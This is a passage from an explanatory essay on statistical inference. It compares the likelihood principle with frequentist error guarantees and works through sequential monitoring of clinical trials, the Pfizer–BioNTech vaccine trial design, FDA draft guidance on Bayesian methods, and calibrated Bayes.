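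Typicality depends on the plan, so it violates the likelihood principle. After 9 heads and 3 tails, the typicality of a fair coin is 0.146 under the twelve-flip plan and 0.158 under the three-tail plan. The second figure includes the 12.5% chance that the first three flips are all tails, an outcome that fits a fair coin worse than the observed result does.

Martin, as well as Jiang and colleagues, describes a way to make the measure obey the likelihood principle. For each θ, we calculate its typicality under every model that could have given the observed likelihood function, and report the supremum (the largest value, or the limit if there is no largest). The result no longer depends on which of these models was used, and it keeps the frequentist guarantee because it is never lower than the typicality under the true model. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be significantly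 less efficient.

If we allow every stopping rule, with no limit on the number of flips, the method can never rule out any value of θ between 0 and 1. One such rule ends the study on the observed record and, on any other sequence of flips, continues until the relative likelihood of a fair coin is as low as the observed 0.21. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this is certain to happen eventually even if the coin is fair, so the supremum is 1. The same argument applies to every other θ between 0 and 1 and to any record.

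The problem is the same as in the 0-to-100 example, because the relative likelihood compares θ with whichever value fits the data best. If we use the average likelihood m(x) instead of its maximum, Ville's inequality limits the supremum to L(θ)/m(x). For a fair coin after 9 heads and 3 tails, this limit is 0.70, the same as Walley's second score.

Martin also suggests a compromise in which the researcher takes the supremum over only the stopping rules that seem plausible. A researcher who is sure that the study followed either the twelve-flip plan or the three-tail plan can report 0.158 for a fair coin without knowing which. That is slightly higher than the 0.146 they would report if they knew it was the twelve-flip plan, and far below the 0.70 they would report if they allowed for every possible stopping rule.

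## How should someone choose when long-run guarantees matter?

Methods that satisfy both principles give wider intervals than methods designed for a single sampling plan, so they need more data to reach the same precision. Researchers who cannot collect the extra data have to decide how much a long-run guarantee matters, and that depends on which series of repetitions they have in mind.

### Four meanings of "frequentist"

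Berger separates four positions that statisticians hold when they call themselves frequentists. An empirical frequentist holds that when people apply a procedure to many different real problems, the accuracy it reports should match the accuracy it achieves. Berger considers this the gold standard and thinks Bayesians should accept it too. For example, a program might help users state their priors and then calculate credible intervals. If the intervals claim 90% probability on average but only 70% of them contain the true value, the program is misleading, perhaps because it lets users choose priors that are too narrow.

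A procedural frequentist imagines repeating one problem with θ fixed, as the strong repeated-sampling principle requires. If a procedure has its stated coverage at every θ, that coverage also holds in real use, where the long run can include intervals for different values of θ.

A doctor cannot judge how far to trust a successful trial from its Type I error rate alone, because the answer also depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and that each trial has a 2.5% Type I error rate and detects a working drug 80% of the time. About 80 working drugs and 22 useless ones succeed, so 22% of the successes are false. If 500 of the drugs worked, only 3% of the successes would be false, even though the error rate would be the same.

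Berger's other example is a company that tests one drug for pain relief, then for lower blood pressure, then for weight loss, each at the 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The company can make a false claim only if it rejects the first true null hypothesis it tests, so the chance of making any false claim is at most 5%. But each added claim can only lower the probability that all the claims are right. Berger doubts anyone would bet on a hundred such claims all being correct.

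A computational frequentist requires only that a method average over possible data in some way, as a p-value does. Berger gives this requirement no weight. He once received an email about a test of θ = 0.5 against θ > 0.5 in which 4 of 20 trials succeeded. The p-value was 0.999, and the analysts took it as overwhelming evidence for θ = 0.5, although 4 successes in 20 trials is strong evidence against both hypotheses.

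A conditional frequentist reports accuracy for cases like the one observed, as in Welch's example with the distance between two measurements. Berger thinks this improves on the empirical standard but is much harder to carry out.

### Five practical questions

Someone who will use a procedure many times has the most to gain from a guarantee, and also the best chance of finding a realistic prior. For example, a company that runs thousands of online experiments can estimate from past results how large real effects tend to be. Even then, a guarantee over all studies may not hold for the ones a reader sees. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 medical trials. When the p-value was between 0.001 and 0.05, about one in ten of the 95% intervals missed the true effect, because trials that overestimate an effect are more likely to reach significance.

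The choice also depends on who is harmed by a mistake. If a company tests its own drug, patients suffer much of the harm from a false success while the company profits. Patients have no reason to accept the company's prior, but they can check an error rate without agreeing on a prior. Analysts who would bear the losses themselves, as when a factory tests its own parts, can weigh those losses directly and may not need a separate guarantee.

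Sometimes nobody knows how serious an error would be until the data are in. An ordinary test loses its guarantee if the researcher picks the significance level after seeing the data, but Brannath and Fischer describe how e-values allow that choice. Suppose a false rejection at level α counts as a loss of 1/α, which is 100 at the 1% level and 20 at the 5% level. A researcher who rejects only when the e-value is at least 1/α has an average loss of at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, even if they chose α after seeing the data.

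A prior is easier to defend if it summarises real frequencies or earlier studies than if it expresses one person's opinion. When other people must accept the result, the analyst should show how much the conclusion changes under the priors those people would choose.

A frequentist guarantee also requires researchers to know their plan and keep to it. Patra and Jha report that 96% of standard psychology articles found support for their first hypothesis, against 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. The comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from unpublished failures and how much from researchers changing their plans.

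A researcher who needs to change a plan midway can sometimes keep the long-run guarantee. Suppose the plan was to take 200 measurements and run a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, and z is 1.5 after the first 100. If there is no effect, the planned test now has a 10.2% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis. Brannath and Fischer explain that the researcher may replace the rest of the study with any new design, as long as the new test uses only the new data and has an error rate of at most 10.2%. This works only if the original plan is known.

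The choice also depends on how far one trusts the model. A Bayesian needs a complete model of the data, but a frequentist can sometimes do with less, as the health agency did when it used known selection probabilities and assumed nothing about infection rates. Little (2006), in *Calibrated Bayes*, counts this flexibility among the strengths of frequentist methods. Many frequentist methods still fail if the model is wrong, however, as happened when the coin flips came in identical pairs.

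In the table, a "both-ways" method is one like the rule that keeps every θ with L(θ) > 0.05 m(x).

| Question | Bayesian with a fixed prior | Frequentist with a fixed plan | Both-ways method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will people use it many times? | Accurate on average if the prior matches the real mix of problems | Accurate at every θ, but an error rate does not give the share of successes that are false | Accurate at every θ, with wider intervals |
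| Who bears the cost of errors? | Can weigh the costs directly, if those affected accept the prior | Limits false alarms without agreement on a prior | Limits false alarms even if the researcher stops when it suits them, but needs more data |
| Can others accept the prior? | Uses earlier evidence, but a bad prior can mislead | Needs no prior, but a strict test makes no use of earlier evidence | A bad prior widens the interval but does not break the guarantee |
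| Do we know the plan, and did researchers keep to it? | Needs no plan if the stopping rule is noninformative | Loses the guarantee after unplanned changes, unless the researcher repairs it in time | Needs no stopping plan |
| Do we trust the model? | Needs a complete model | Can sometimes rely on random selection alone | Usually needs a complete model |

The methods in the both-ways column need more data. In Patra and Jha's simulation of studies with a hundred looks at the data, their e-value method gave false alarms in 2.2% of studies, below the 5% allowed, and that caution reduces power.

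### A trial with five looks

Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo, and the analysts examine the results five times, each after the same number of additional patients. They use a flat prior and declare success as soon as the posterior probability that the drug helps exceeds 0.975. With roughly normal data this probability is Φ(z), so they stop when z passes 1.96. A useless drug would succeed in 2.5% of trials with one look and in about 7.1% with five.

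The analysts can bring the rate back to 2.5% by raising the threshold. Pocock's constant for five looks is 2.413, and Φ(2.413) is 0.992, so they would require a posterior probability of 0.992 at every look. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that is much higher than usual at the early looks and only slightly higher at the last. Their rule requires z to reach 2.04√(5/k) at look k.

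The analysts can also leave the threshold at 0.975 and change the prior. Take a normal prior centred on zero benefit that carries as much information as n₀ patients. After n real patients, the posterior probability of benefit is

Φ(z √(n/(n + n₀))),

so success requires z > 1.96 √(1 + n₀/n). If n₀ is 27% of the planned number of patients, the overall error rate is again 2.5%. This is a sceptical prior, and it works as if the analysts had already seen those patients and found no benefit on average.

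| Look | Flat prior, threshold 0.975 | Flat prior, threshold 0.992 | O'Brien–Fleming | Sceptical prior, threshold 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 2.54 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.21 |
| Chance that a useless drug succeeds | 7.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The entries for each look are the values of z that the drug must reach. Because the cutoffs are higher, a trial must allow for more patients to keep a 90% chance of detecting a given benefit. Compared with a trial with one look, it must allow for about 21% more patients with Pocock's cutoff and less than 3% more with O'Brien and Fleming's. If the drug works as well as the planners hoped, either trial will probably stop before it reaches its maximum.

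Suppose z is 2.2 at the fifth look. Under a flat prior, the posterior probability of benefit is 0.986, which satisfies the likelihood principle because it would be the same if the analysts had looked only once. The decision violates the principle because it depends on the number of planned looks. With these data, the trial succeeds if one look was planned with a threshold of 0.975, but fails if five were planned with a threshold of 0.992.

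A Bayesian can argue that the approval threshold should depend on the losses from wrong decisions. To minimise expected loss, someone should approve a drug when its posterior probability of benefit exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the loss from approving a useless drug and M is the loss from rejecting a good one. A threshold of 0.975 is therefore right for someone who thinks F is 39 times M, and 0.992 for someone who thinks it is about 125 times M. On this argument, four additional looks at the data don't justify raising the threshold, because they don't make a useless drug any more harmful.

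A regulator can reply that nobody believes the flat prior. If the benefits of real drugs follow the sceptical prior above, 90% of drugs with z = 1.96 at the first look have a benefit, whereas the flat prior gives 97.5%. Among drugs with z = 1.96 at the fifth look, 96% have a benefit. In that case, the flat-prior threshold is too lenient, especially early in the trial, and repeated looks give a company more chances to take advantage of this.

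The sceptical prior meets both sides' concerns if the analysts hold it for reasons unrelated to the number of looks. They can then use the 0.975 threshold at any look and obey the likelihood principle. The error rate would be 1.4% with a single look at the end and 2.5% with all five. If they chose 27% because it gives an error rate of 2.5% for five looks, they would need a different prior for ten, and their conclusions would again depend on the planned number of looks.

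### The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine trial

Pfizer and BioNTech used a design of this kind to test their Covid-19 vaccine in 2020. They gave about half of 43,000 volunteers the vaccine and the rest a placebo, and counted how many in each group fell ill. Efficacy is the proportional reduction in the illness rate. *Protocol C4591001 (PF-07302048) Statistical Analysis Plan* (2022), which Pfizer approved in November 2020, defines success as a high posterior probability that efficacy is above 30%.

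The calculation depends only on θ, the share of all cases that occur in the vaccine group. If efficacy is 30%, there are 70 cases in the vaccine group for every 100 in the placebo group, so θ is 70/170, or 0.412. The companies gave θ a Beta(0.7, 1) prior, whose mean is 0.412. This prior carries less information than two cases. It gives a probability of 0.54 that efficacy is above 30% and allows for a vaccine that makes illness many times more common.

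The companies required a probability above 0.995 at each interim look and above 0.986 at the final analysis, planned for 164 cases. They chose these thresholds to hold the one-sided Type I error rate at 2.5%. Under the final threshold, the trial could succeed with at most 53 of the 164 cases in the vaccine group, since 54 would have given a posterior probability of about 0.985. A trial with a single look at 164 cases could have allowed 54 and still kept its error rate below 2.5%. The interim looks lowered the limit by only one case because the strict early thresholds added little to the error rate.

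The companies dropped an interim analysis planned at 32 cases and first analysed the results in November 2020, when there were 94 cases. A frequentist can accept this change because dropping an interim analysis only lowers the chance of a false success, provided that the results did not influence the decision.

In the final analysis, 8 of the 170 cases were in the vaccine group. The estimated efficacy was 95%, with a 95% credible interval from 90.3% to 97.6%, and the probability that efficacy was above 30% was more than 0.9999. The Clopper–Pearson method applied to the same counts gives a confidence interval from about 90.0% to 97.9%. The result was so strong that neither the prior nor the number of analyses had any practical effect.

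The mixture of methods still caused confusion. Ji and Yuan (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis*, point out that some presentations of the results labelled the credible intervals as confidence intervals. They also criticise the published paper for reporting the posterior probabilities in its discussion but not among its main results. Statisticians also disagree about the analysis itself. Gasparini (2024), in *On Some Modeling Issues in Estimating Vaccine Efficacy*, disputes Stephen Senn's account of the prior and the final Bayesian analysis.

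A trial could instead follow the likelihood principle throughout. *Adaptive treatment allocation and selection in multi-arm clinical trials* suggests that researchers could monitor a vaccine trial openly, tracking the posterior probability continuously instead of at a few planned looks, and stop when it passed a preset threshold. During a pandemic, this could bring a good vaccine into use sooner. But with a flat prior, a threshold of 0.975 and a hundred looks, a treatment with no benefit would pass the threshold in nearly 20% of trials. Open monitoring therefore needs either a much higher threshold or a prior that the public has reason to trust.

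### What the FDA asks for

*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) sets out how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thinks companies should use Bayesian methods in the main analysis of a trial. The FDA published it in January as a draft for comment. It is not binding, and the FDA marked it ["not for implementation"]().

In ordinary trials, the FDA almost always expects a one-sided Type I error rate of no more than 2.5% across all the main claims. A Bayesian trial usually declares success when

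Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the benefit, a is the smallest benefit that counts and c is the required probability. The FDA allows companies to choose c so that the error rate is 2.5%, by algebra in simple cases and by simulating many trials in complicated ones. It thinks this suits trials that use Bayesian methods to manage a complex design, or whose prior expresses a lack of relevant information. The vaccine trial fits this description. The FDA also mentions sceptical priors as an alternative to raising the threshold.

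The FDA does not always require this calibration. If the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial, a company can propose to interpret the posterior probability directly. If the posterior probability that the drug is effective is 0.98, the probability that it is ineffective is 0.02, and the company and the agency can discuss whether that is small enough. Companies can also propose thresholds that take account of a drug's risks, the seriousness of the disease and the losses from each kind of mistake.

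An example shows why the FDA makes this exception. Suppose that an earlier trial with 50 patients found an average benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, and that a new trial will have 100 patients. If the company combines the two trials with a flat initial prior, the posterior probability of a benefit passes 0.975 when the average benefit in the new trial is above 0.14. A drug with no benefit would reach that average in 8.1% of new trials. To reduce this rate to 2.5%, the company must raise the threshold to 0.992, which requires an average benefit of 0.196 in the new trial, the same cutoff as for a company with no earlier trial.

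The same holds for other numbers. The posterior probability rises with the average benefit in the new trial, so any threshold on the probability is a cutoff on that average, and only one cutoff gives an error rate of 2.5%. The earlier evidence therefore can't improve the decision if the error rate is strictly controlled. The FDA accepted this kind of borrowing for Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that it approved in 2022. The main analysis of the final trial formally incorporated results from an earlier, smaller one.

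Borrowing from earlier trials is risky because companies are more likely to run a large trial after an encouraging small one, so the earlier results will overstate the benefit on average. The FDA asks companies to justify which data they borrow and how heavily they rely on them, and to show that the prior reflects the outside evidence comprehensively.

For trials without calibration, the FDA suggests other long-run measures, including the proportion of successful trials in which the drug works. That proportion, which differed between the two groups of 1,000 drugs, depends on how many drugs work to begin with. The FDA notes that Bayesian false positives are counted among positive conclusions, whereas Type I errors are counted among drugs that don't work.

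### Design and analysis

Someone who obeys the likelihood principle can still care about long-run guarantees before the study, because the principle applies only once the outcome is known. Before then, a Bayesian has to average over the possible data, just as a frequentist does. Berger writes that Type I error and power are key quantities in designing an experiment "even for a Bayesian", although a Bayesian would not usually report them as a measure of error afterwards.

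The Bayesian version of power averages over θ as well as over the data. Suppose that a measurement has standard deviation 1, and a study succeeds when its flat-prior probability of benefit exceeds 0.975. With 100 measurements, the study succeeds with probability 0.85 if the true benefit is 0.3. If the planner is unsure of the benefit and gives it a N(0.3, 0.15²) prior, the average probability of success is 0.72. With 400 measurements, this average rises to 0.90. No amount of data can raise it above 0.977, the prior probability that there is any benefit.

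This calculation uses two priors, which the FDA calls the design prior and the analysis prior. The design prior generates possible benefits, and the final analysis uses the analysis prior. They can differ because a company may use its own expectations to decide whether a study is worth running, while the analysis must persuade others. The FDA also recommends trying pessimistic design priors, to see how often the study would mislead if those expectations were wrong.

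Choosing a sample size in this way does not violate the likelihood principle. The five-look trial with a threshold of 0.992 does, because its design affects what the analysts do with data they already have. A Bayesian could avoid the conflict by committing to the threshold for reasons of cost, then using simulation to choose the number of looks and patients. If the simulated error rate were too high, they could plan fewer looks or start them later without changing the threshold.

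### Calibrated Bayes and its critics

Little wants statisticians to settle on one approach, and objects that pragmatists who use whichever method seems to work must still choose when the methods disagree. Little also thinks that frequentist methods can fail to give a satisfactory answer even to simple problems. Suppose that seven measurements have a mean of 1 and a sample standard deviation of 1. The 95% t interval is 1 ± 0.92. If we know that the true standard deviation is 1.5, the interval becomes 1 ± 1.11. If we know only that it is at least 1.5, the t interval still has exact 95% coverage, but it is narrower than the interval for a standard deviation of exactly 1.5. Little knows of no interval with exact coverage that takes proper account of the bound. A Bayesian who restricts the usual prior to standard deviations of at least 1.5 gets 1 ± 1.45.

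Little's solution is calibrated Bayes, which builds on the work of George Box and Donald Rubin. The statistician draws conclusions from the posterior under a chosen model, but uses frequentist ideas, such as posterior predictive checks, to assess the model itself. In the five-look trial, this could mean simulating trials with realistic benefits, finding that the flat prior gives overconfident conclusions at the early looks, and replacing it.

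The compromise is weakest at the boundary between choosing a model and drawing conclusions from it, where Little admits it is still sketchy. A regulator also needs more than a well-checked model, since a prior can pass every check on past drugs and still allow more than 2.5% of ineffective drugs to succeed. Little notes that each school cites the problem of repeated looks at the data as a counterexample to the other.

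Gelman (2026), in *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, describes a similar division of labour, which he credits to Rubin. Bayesian statistics produces conclusions from data and assumptions, and frequentist statistics evaluates conclusions, whatever method produced them. A Bayesian can therefore use both. But Gelman dislikes the usual corrections for multiple comparisons because they guard against every effect being exactly zero, a case he considers generally irrelevant. A regulator's 2.5% is open to a similar objection because it applies to a drug with exactly no benefit.

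Gelman counts any evaluation that assumes a distribution for the data as frequentist, including one that averages over θ. By that definition, a Bayesian whose prior is right meets the frequentist standard automatically. One of his readers, commenting as Ram, argued that the real dispute is about whether a property must hold at every value of θ, which is the stricter standard behind confidence intervals. Gelman replied that a Bayesian need not care about the worst case. His compromise suits a researcher who can name a realistic range of values for θ, but it gives up the guarantee at every value, which a sceptical outsider wants most.

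Another comment was that in some hard problems no Bayesian method meets the frequentist goal, so a statistician must choose between using a Bayesian method and meeting that goal. The survey with missing test results is close to such a case, because a Bayesian could succeed in both towns only by building the selection probabilities into the model.

Patra and Jha hold that a result supports a claim only if the claim, the way researchers ran the study and the guarantee of the method all match. They do not try to unify the two schools. In their example, a school district tests a reading app on 100 pupils and compares them with 100 others. The app raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.034 and a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.58. But the district had decided that a gain below 0.2 would not be worth the cost. A flat prior gives a probability of about 0.76 that the gain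 exceeds 0.2, and a one-sided test of that question gives a p-value of about 0.24. The two schools agree here that the evidence for a worthwhile gain is much weaker than the evidence for any gain at all.

Little would probably say such pluralism puts off the choice, because it does not settle what to do when two methods fit the claim but disagree. If the district had checked the scores every week and stopped when they looked good, the probability of 0.76 would still be valid for anyone who believed the prior, but the p-value would not. The district would then have to decide whether it trusted the prior enough to buy the app.
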